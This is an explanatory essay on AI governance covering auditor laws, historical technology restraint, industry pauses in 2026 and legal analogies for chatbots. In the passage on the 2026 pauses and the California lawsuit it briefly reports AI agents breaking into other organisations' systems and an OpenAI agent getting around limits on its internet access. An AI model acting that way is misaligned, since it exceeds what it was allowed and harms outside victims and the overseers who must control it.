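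AI companies made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and their record gives some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping those promises, and the average score was 53 percent. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not tell.

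AI companies have also promised to admit outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter saying evaluators should keep full editorial control and get as much access as a company's own safety staff (Jefferson Public Radio). A company could make its promise more credible by putting those terms in a public contract.

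California has started by regulating the auditors of AI companies. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029 (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months. A companion law, SB 813, lets the state grant and revoke a special designation for expert auditors. Under that law, a company may pay its auditor market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

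The first draft of SB 813 would have offered a defence in court to any developer with a certified model, and a later draft would have had courts presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care. The final law says only that an audit is relevant evidence, which gives developers less reason to get one. Dropping the legal protection was probably wise. Issuers shopped for favourable mortgage ratings partly because financial rules relied on them, and AI developers would have a similar reason to shop for a certificate that protected them from lawsuits.

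From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire independent auditors every year, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. State officials will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. The audits check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer could make them easier to pass by promising less. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (CBS News). Common standards would address that objection and also keep developers from weakening their own audits.

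The fines are also small. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. At its July revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 25 minutes, so bad publicity would probably worry the company more than a fine.

In November a panel that advises California's governor recommended going much further. Under its proposals, the state would set the standards, license the auditors and see their unredacted findings. The state could also order a dangerous model to be shut down. The table shows the status of each arrangement in early December 2026.

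| Arrangement | Who pays the auditor | Who chooses the auditor | Who can punish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not specified; normally the company | The company | Nobody, under the accord itself | Signed in September; voluntary |
| Promises of embedded evaluators | Not settled; Anthropic favours a shared pool | The company | Nobody, unless a contract says so | Voluntary |
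| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company | The company | The state can strike off auditors | Signed in September; registration due to open in 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | The company | The attorney general can fine developers | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 |
| California's November proposals | The company | Possibly the state | The state, over auditors and developers | Not law |

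Under all the arrangements in force, the company still chooses its auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with those companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR has historically declined payment from the companies it evaluates, so the pressure can't come only from money. A company that controls access to its models can pressure even an evaluator who works for free. Siegel-Singh's proposal that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool would therefore need to include a legal right of access.

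Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology has a different concern, that companies do the minimum when an audit is compulsory (Jefferson Public Radio). That is a real drawback, but the Gujarat factories were already under compulsory audits, and better-designed audits made them pollute less.

In November, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks by the company's agents. Lawsuits finally exposed the tobacco companies, but only after forty years. If California's case goes far enough, the state may not have to wait that long to demand internal documents about what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

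The California panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. The US nearly did something similar in finance in 2010, when the Senate voted to have a public board choose which agency would first rate each new mortgage-type security. But the final law only asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through on the panel's plan. In a statement quoted by CalMatters, Becerra promises quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers but doesn't mention who would choose the auditors.

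## Have societies held back other technologies?

Audits and approvals are of little use if nobody can stop a dangerous technology that people want. Societies have held back several useful technologies, some for decades, so the belief of many people in AI that someone will always build such a technology is false as a general rule. But in most of the clear cases people had a good substitute or little to gain soon, whereas AI developers expect large gains within a few years from a technology that has no substitute.

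| Technology | What people held back | Who did so | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Some experiments | Biologists, then US health officials | 1974 to 1976 |
| Human cloning | Cloning to produce a baby | Governments and doctors | Since 1997 |
| Biological weapons | Making and storing them | Members of a treaty, though some cheated | Since 1975 |
| Nuclear power | New plants, or all plants | Voters, regulators and governments in some countries | Since the 1970s |
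| Genetically modified crops | Growing most of them | The European Union (EU) and its members | Since 1998 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Making and using them | Nearly every government | Since 1989 |

### A pause that researchers chose

Gene splicing, also called recombinant DNA, is the closest case to a pause on AI research. In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and some colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, because they worried that the technique might produce bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes for cancer. As Aidinoff and Kaiser point out, Berg's group went further than Szilard, who had only asked physicists not to publish. The scientists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 extended the pause and sorted experiments by risk. In June 1976 the US government issued rules, based largely on their advice, for research funded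 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) relays Berg's claim that university and industry laboratories everywhere observed the pause in gene-splicing experiments. The laboratories badly wanted to use gene splicing and had no substitute for it. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by altered bacteria. But the pause was short and covered only some experiments, and few laboratories could do the work. NIH also paid for much of the research, so it could attach rules to the money.

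A later attempt went less well. In 2015 scientists called for a halt to editing human embryos for pregnancy, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the first babies from edited embryos. He went to prison for three years. Vermeer calls this a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew about his work and didn't stop him. Vermeer thinks agreement was easier in 1975 because a small group was discussing technical safety, while embryo editing raised ethical questions and involved more people and money. AI looks more like embryo editing in all of these respects.

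### Weak demand

Five Soviet scientists joined the consensus at Asilomar while their government was building a secret programme to engineer germs for war. The next month, the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The Soviet Union was a member, but the treaty, which banned such weapons, provided for no inspectors. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

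Most members seem to have kept to the treaty, but it worked mainly on states that had little use for the weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969, when it already had a huge nuclear arsenal and doubted that germs would be much use in battle. One member that did want the weapons violated the treaty for nearly two decades.

Dozens of countries have banned human cloning, and nobody has produced a verified human clone, although the technology had vocal supporters. Scientists announced Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult, in 1997. Karpf writes in *The myth of technological inevitability* that over the next five years, the magazine WIRED repeatedly argued that human cloning was the future and that people should get used to it.

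The bans on human cloning were easy to maintain. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and no doctor could defend using a procedure with that success rate on people. Most couples who can't conceive have other options, and a government that wanted to clone geniuses would have to wait twenty years for the clones to grow up.

### Substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers. For many uses, the substitutes that people often credit for this weren't ready in 1987, and the treaty gave chemical companies a reason to finish developing them. Restraint can therefore help produce substitutes, and a government that wanted to slow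 down general-purpose AI could likewise pay for narrower systems that do some of the same jobs.

The Montreal Protocol also had an unusual advantage in verification. When factories in eastern China secretly used a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists noticed because they were measuring it in the air, but air measurements can't reveal a secret AI training run.

Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops mostly moved their cultivation elsewhere. The EU approved no new ones for planting or food between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize. Farmers outside the EU plant about 200 million hectares of modified crops, and European livestock eat imported modified soya. Europeans gave up little, because ordinary crops already fed them well.

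Nuclear power is the best-documented case. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and Italy has had none running since 1990. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Costs rose largely because safety rules changed. No American reactor begun between 1978 and 2013 ever ran.

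How much Americans gave up depends on what one compares nuclear power with. The case study supposes that, under better rules, nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, the yearly saving would be:

800 million megawatt-hours × $20 = $16 billion

Compared with natural gas, the saving would be close to zero. Between 2010 and 2022, gas rose from 24 to 40 percent of American electricity while coal fell from 45 to 20 percent, so power companies had a cheap substitute and used it. Gas kills more people through air pollution and warms the climate, but power companies don't pay for most of that harm.

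Germany is better evidence that a country will accept losses to restrain a technology, since it closed reactors that were already running. The case study cites research estimating that shutting half of them cost $3.4 billion and caused 1,100 early deaths each year, with yearly benefits of $0.2 billion. Neighboring France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power.

### Is AI too useful to stop?

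Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, turn this pattern into a rule. They argue that societies could hold back nuclear power because other fuels were available, and cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, they think efforts to prevent it will fail. They cite failed attempts by Catholic rulers to censor the printing press and by Britain to keep industrial machinery from its rivals. They also note that people often invent the same thing independently, as when two men in different countries discovered the modern way of making aluminium in 1886.

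The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. That doesn't make them wrong, and their rule fits most of the cases above. But simultaneous invention means only that no single inventor is essential, which has little bearing on whether governments can restrict the invention.

Sceptics argue that societies hold back technologies only when the temptation to build them is weak. They say nuclear weapons, which have no equal, are a better guide than nuclear power. Yet *Paths Untaken* (2022), an article by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, reports that states have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This counts against the sceptics' rule without refuting it, since some of those states had American protection as a substitute. But the rule begins to look too flexible, because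 no case of restraint can count against it if every one is attributed to weak temptation.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago reads the essay as telling people that they can't beat automation and might as well join in. But Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. That concession matters because most people who want to slow AI down are asking for delay.

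### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without thinking hard about it. She lists valuable technologies that she believes caution or ethics has greatly slowed, including fracking, geoengineering and much medical research. For example, she says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year.

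She adds that economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Penicillin isn't a case of restraint, since nobody was trying to stop its development. It is also a poor guide to AI in 2026, because companies are already investing heavily in AI.

The most common objection is that if one country slows down, another will race ahead. Grace replies that AI may not be an arms race at all, and she uses a simple game to explain why. Two rivals each choose whether to build powerful AI, at a cost of 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance p that the AI destroys everything, which costs each side 10. Against a rival who holds back, building is worth:

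−1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p

If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0, and building is better only if p is below 0.45. If the rival builds, holding back is worth −10 and building is worth −(1 + 10p), so building is better if p is below 0.9. Grace works through the case where p is 0.5, in which each side should do whatever the other does.

Grace stresses that these numbers are invented, and they make losing to a rival as bad as extinction. If extinction is ten times worse than losing, the first threshold drops from 45 percent to about 8 percent. She reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, so whether AI is an arms race depends on small changes in the assumptions. Each side in the game also needs to know what the other is doing. A government that expects its rival to cheat will build anyway unless it thinks disaster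 is nearly certain.

Grace's argument counters the claim that racing is obviously rational. It gives much less reason to expect restraint, because that depends on what presidents and chief executives believe about p, and many of them seem to think it is low.

### How often does restraint happen?

AI Impacts, where Grace works, has looked for "resisted temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

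AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws some general lessons from them. Regulators tend to be cautious because they get the blame when something they approved goes wrong, but rarely when a delay leads to deaths. Social norms can also hold back a technology. Opposition from scientists and campaigners stopped even small experiments in cooling the planet, though geoengineering might be worth over a trillion dollars a year. But norms can weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

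AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is that no single party stood to collect most of the value. A vaccine company couldn't have charged for all the lives it would have saved by finishing a month early. AI companies can charge their users directly, so they have more reason to resist being held back. AI Impacts also notes that the danger from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, while a single AI system might be enough to cause a disaster. Rules that stopped nine out of ten projects would therefore make nuclear power much safer but might not prevent an AI disaster.

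These cases show that societies can hold back a technology, but turning them into a base rate would be very hard. Heninger's group was searching for restraint, so its cases don't show how often people went ahead with a tempting technology. Maas has a longer list of about 160 possible cases, but nobody knows how many tempting technologies there have been. If there have been 1,000, the list covers 16 percent of them, but if there have been 10,000, it covers 1.6 percent.

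The count of 160 cases is uncertain too. Many of the cases need more research, and some may not be restraint at all. Verfassungsblog attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but their short range seems at least as good an explanation. But the list probably also misses many cases, because a committee's quiet rejection of a weapon leaves few records and is easier to overlook than a failed ban, which is often famous.

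### The failure of encryption controls

The attempt to restrict encryption is the famous failure to hold back a technology that most resembles the case of AI. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government needed encryption. Then academics invented public key cryptography, which lets strangers send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to get the academics' funding cut off. According to Vermeer, it also warned a professional society that a conference on cryptography would break arms export rules. After newspapers and Congress objected, the NSA and universities negotiated a limited review of research.

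That agreement lasted only while few businesses cared about encryption. By the 1990s banks and online shops needed strong encryption, but the government still treated it as a munition and let companies export only weak versions. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. MIT Press printed the code as a book, because American law strongly protects books. The government abandoned most of the controls around 2000.

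Vermeer thinks the export controls probably limited how widely strong encryption spread. But people who really wanted it could get it, and they were the ones the NSA worried about most. American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The weak encryption made for export also stayed in common software for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could make modern browsers and websites use it.

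### What can governments control?

Vermeer compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He concludes that governments have controlled physical things much better than knowledge or code. The United States couldn't keep the principles of the atomic bomb secret for long, but inspectors can still look for uranium. The first four rows of the table follow Vermeer, and the last two apply his tests to AI.

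| Technology | Serious risk to safety or security? | Hard to start developing or using? | Physical things to control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No, when it began | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training a frontier model | Experts disagree | Yes | Yes, mainly chips |
| Running a published model | Depends on the model | No | Very little |

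Vermeer suggests borrowing from nuclear governance if AI is dangerous and takes vast resources to build. If the risks are small, he would leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as the American government did with the internet. If AI is dangerous and easy to build, he prefers the example of genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on norms, and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

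The distinction is useful because a model can move from the fifth row to the last overnight, when its developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them. Restraint is therefore most likely to work before a model is trained. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, because other countries can copy a design once they know it works.

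Vermeer's advice on dangerous but accessible AI is less convincing. He leaves weapons out of his account of genetic engineering, so the Soviet weapons programme doesn't count against it. The biologists of 1975 also agreed that the risks were worth taking seriously, while Vermeer says AI researchers don't agree on this. Without that agreement, norms may restrain only the people who were already careful.

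### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause on training the most powerful models. Vermeer notes that developers ignored the call, including many who had signed it. He thought the outcome might be different after an incident that made the danger obvious. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tested this. Afterwards, both companies whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems stopped some of their work.

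OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access in September, the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

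So competition doesn't rule out every pause. But each company stopped its own work after failures of its own, and each decided for itself when to restart. The August pauses lasted weeks, while some gene-splicing experiments stopped for about two years. AI companies could also keep selling their existing models, so a short pause cost them fairly little. A long one would cost far more if rivals kept improving their models.

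Anthropic had already changed its policy for this reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In Grace's game, Anthropic would be a player who holds back only if the other side does.

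Recent appeals for the AI industry to slow down together include the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay, which asks companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and governments to cooperate across borders. Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). An agreement without Meta would be much weaker than the one Berg described, which he said every laboratory had observed.

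Berg's group also had a government willing to turn its pause into rules. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026), and by early December Congress had passed none of the bills that would let the government block a release. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, so they could need the government's help.

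If the United States slowed AI development, the work could still move elsewhere, as it did when Europe held back on genetically modified crops. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The agreement does not commit them to slow down, but Grace's game suggests that they would need this kind of contact first, because each would want to know that the other had stopped.

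## How have analogies changed AI law and policy?

A government that thinks of AI development as a race has less reason to slow down, whether or not it is one. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) warned that metaphors for AI emphasise competition over cooperation. Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026) adds that the race metaphor draws attention to speed and away from safety. In July 2025 the White House named its AI strategy *Winning the Race* and compared the task to the space race.

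An analogy can affect policy even if it is a bad one, but the effect is hard to measure. Experiments have found modest effects or none. The clearest effects are in the courts, where judges must decide which existing rules apply to a new technology.

### Five points of influence

Maas's survey for LawAI identifies five points at which a comparison can matter: invention, research, the political agenda, policymaking and law.

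His example for invention is Soviet computing. In the 1950s Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between minds and machines, and scientists came to treat computers as tools to think with. The Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987, four years after the American military began a $1 billion programme to build machines that think. But the philosophers were part of a wider campaign against American ideas, so politics may have mattered more than the comparison.

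Maas relays an argument that comparing software code with legal text encouraged legal scholars to study how code affects society. Campaigners helped get blinding lasers and landmines banned by stressing the terrible injuries they cause. The same approach has worked less well against autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots".

The main example in policymaking is "cyberspace", a word from science fiction. The American military used it to describe the internet as a domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space. Armed forces organise themselves around domains, so this description suggested that the internet needed its own command. Maas argues that the word expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command, which started work in 2010.

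The military had other reasons to create the command. In 2008 malicious software had spread from a USB drive into its classified networks, which needed defending whatever they were called. The word probably had more influence on who was put in charge of defending other networks. Private companies own most of the internet, and officials who thought of computer viruses as a public health problem might have given more of that work to a civilian agency.

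American judges in the mid-2000s compared search engines with newspaper editorials. The Constitution protects an editor's choice of what to print, so this comparison helped search companies defend their choice of what to show.

Copyright lawsuits over AI have also produced competing analogies. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Some defenders of the generators compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture.

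Judges also disagree about such comparisons. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether AI companies could train language models on books without permission. William Alsup compared the training to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, Vince Chhabria called that a poor analogy, because teaching children doesn't create a tool that one person can use to produce countless competing books. Both judges found the training in their case lawful, but Chhabria ruled that way largely because the authors who sued had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales. Later authors who bring stronger evidence would have a much better chance of winning under his reasoning than under Alsup's.

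### Is crime a beast or a virus?

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change people's views on policy comes from experiments about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read a version that called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that called it a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime statistics.

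The students then said what the city should do. Some suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, and others suggested social reform, such as better schools. The table shows the share who favoured enforcement in this experiment and four later ones. In the last two experiments, people instead chose what to investigate, and the figures show the share who chose police or prisons.

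| Experiment | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| Several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% |
| Only one word changed | 71% | 54% |
| People gave a synonym for the word, then read a report without it | 64% | 65% |
| One word changed, at the start of the report | 40% | 22% |
| One word changed, at the end of the report | 31% | 36% |

The third experiment suggests that just thinking about beasts or viruses isn't enough to change people's answers. The last experiment suggests that the metaphor has to come early, perhaps because it affects how people interpret the rest of the report. Only 3 percent of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor as an influence, and most named the statistics. But most of those who read about a virus still wanted enforcement.

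A follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found an effect even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) did not find the effect in the four experiments reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*. They added a version of the text that called crime a "problem". They also tested a version without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could suit either metaphor and might have strengthened whichever one was used. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

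The first three of these experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably. The fourth was designed to be large enough, but it also detected no effect. The 18-point gap in the original experiment is between a small and a medium effect by the usual conventions, so the fourth experiment should have had a good chance of detecting a similar gap.

*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, a reply by the original researchers, reported that people's understanding of one of the possible answers had changed since 2011. The researchers found an effect in new experiments and, after accounting for current attitudes to crime, in another laboratory's data. The adjustment is reasonable if the answer's meaning had changed, but adjusting an analysis after a failed replication also gives researchers another chance to find what they expected. Any effect of a single metaphor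 seems to be modest and to depend on conditions that nobody has fully worked out.

### Experiments on AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 people in the United States read articles about AI. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and others referred to the "mechanisms" behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on questions such as who is responsible for harm, or whether humans might lose control of AI.

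A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI, including a passage suggesting that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially, but the articles also contained arguments and warnings, so the experiment can't show whether the nuclear comparison itself had any effect.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, came closer to testing analogies. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes surveys of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Among respondents who read that AI "amplifies" society's biases, agreement that AI is unbiased was about 4 percent lower than in a group that read nothing. Among those who read that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5 percent higher.

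These changes in belief are small, and the institute tested 32 messages against several outcomes, so a few would probably have looked effective by chance. The institute also asked respondents about policies, such as requiring federal approval of training data, but the published charts show only beliefs. It is therefore unclear whether the metaphors changed support for any policy.

Other experiments found changes in policy views, but the messages they tested differed in more than the analogy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating it and increased support for subsidies. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found less support for AI among people who read a "Pandora's box" message than among those who read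 one about social progress. Neither experiment shows how policy views would change if people heard AI compared to nuclear power instead of electricity.

### Is a chatbot a search engine, a publisher or a product?

In court, a comparison can determine who pays for harm. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells someone that a local dentist lost her licence for fraud. Whether she can sue the developer depends partly on what the court compares the chatbot to.

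Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". Such a provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. So a website generally isn't liable for what its users post, but it can be liable for what it writes itself.

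Search engines have usually received this protection. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed a man's lawsuit against Google, whose search results had shown his name beside words from an unrelated case about indecency with a child. Google had shortened the text automatically, but the words came from another website. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains that chatbot developers will probably have the same protection if courts treat chatbots like search engines.

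The comparison works well when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page, but poorly in the dentist's case. Section 230 protects a service because someone else supplied the information, whereas the chatbot made up the accusation against the dentist, so she has no other author to sue. Developers can reply that a chatbot draws everything it writes from other people's text, but a newspaper reporter also draws on what other people have said and written, and the newspaper is still responsible for the article.

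At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI-generated content. The Court then decided the case without settling what the law covers.

Treating the developer as a publisher would remove the protection of Section 230, but the dentist would still have to prove defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and hadn't believed the claim. The host also couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. Publishers can also use free speech as a defence, so this comparison isn't always bad for developers.

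The third comparison is with a manufactured product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The company compared its chatbots' output with books, films and video games, which American law protects as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway replied that the issue was how a chatbot resembled those things, and that the company hadn't explained why its output was speech. She let the mother's product-defect claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas the chatbots expressed.

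The parties agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Neither court based its ruling in *Garcia* or *Walters* on Section 230, and neither ruling binds other courts. By the end of 2025, no federal appeals court had decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot generates.

| If a chatbot is like | Does Section 230 protect the developer? | What a victim usually has to show |
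|---|---|---|
| A search engine | Usually | That the developer helped create the harmful content |
| A publisher | Not for its own words | A false statement, fault and damage |
| A product | Often not, if the claim is about design | A defect that caused an injury |

The product comparison would help the mother in *Garcia* much more than the dentist, because product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage. Maas also warns that thinking of AI as a product can lead regulators to overlook risks during development and harm to people's rights. A court could apply different comparisons to the same system, treating a missing age check as a design defect and a false accusation as something the company published.

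Legislators can settle by statute whether AI counts as a product. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, count software, including AI, as a product. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would also treat AI systems as products.

### Who prefers which comparison?

Companies know that a label can suggest which rules should apply to them. According to Maas, social media platforms have resisted being called "media companies" and prefer "technology companies".

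OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, published in January 2025, compared AI with the early car industry. It argued that Britain held back its car makers with rules such as one requiring a person to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag, while American car makers flourished. OpenAI had a motive to choose this example, since it would benefit from light regulation. That motive is a good reason to check the history, but it doesn't show that the history is wrong.

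The history supports this argument only weakly. Parliament passed the flag rule in 1865 with heavy steam vehicles in mind, and relaxed the rules for light vehicles in 1896, soon after the first petrol cars reached Britain. By the 1930s Britain made more cars than any other country in Europe. American car makers had a much larger market and adopted mass production earlier. The British rules may well have caused some delay, but they don't explain most of the difference between the two countries' car industries.

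Two years before the blueprint, Altman had suggested licensing AI developers and creating a body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's self-interest can't show whether that proposal or the blueprint's opposite one is wrong, because it could explain both. Licensing could keep out small rivals, and light regulation could let the company grow faster.

Investors also use analogies to question motives. In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared people who want AI regulation with the supporters of America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s. These included "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful, and "bootleggers", who made money by selling it illegally. He cast AI executives who might profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. He may be right about some of them, but their motives aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is. Likewise, Andreessen's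 argument isn't wrong just because his own firm invests in AI companies.

Governments can also choose comparisons that suit their goals. A president who wants faster AI development has reason to cite the space race, which the United States won, and little reason to mention races that ended badly.

Critics of AI companies choose their words carefully too. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to describe AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, partly because this draws attention away from fears about human extinction. The institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends the "echo" and "amplifier" metaphors and tells campaigners not to describe bias as accidental or rare. The institute explains the effect it wants each phrase to have, which is unusually clear evidence of motive.

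One sample message is partly inaccurate. It says that health insurers' AI labels patients who have spent less on care as high risk, and so denies extra care to Black patients. The best-known study of such a system, published in *Science* in 2019, found that the software scored people who had cost less as *lower* risk, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for extra help. Such a system can harm Black patients, as the message claims, but a programmer who believed the message's explanation would look for the wrong fault.
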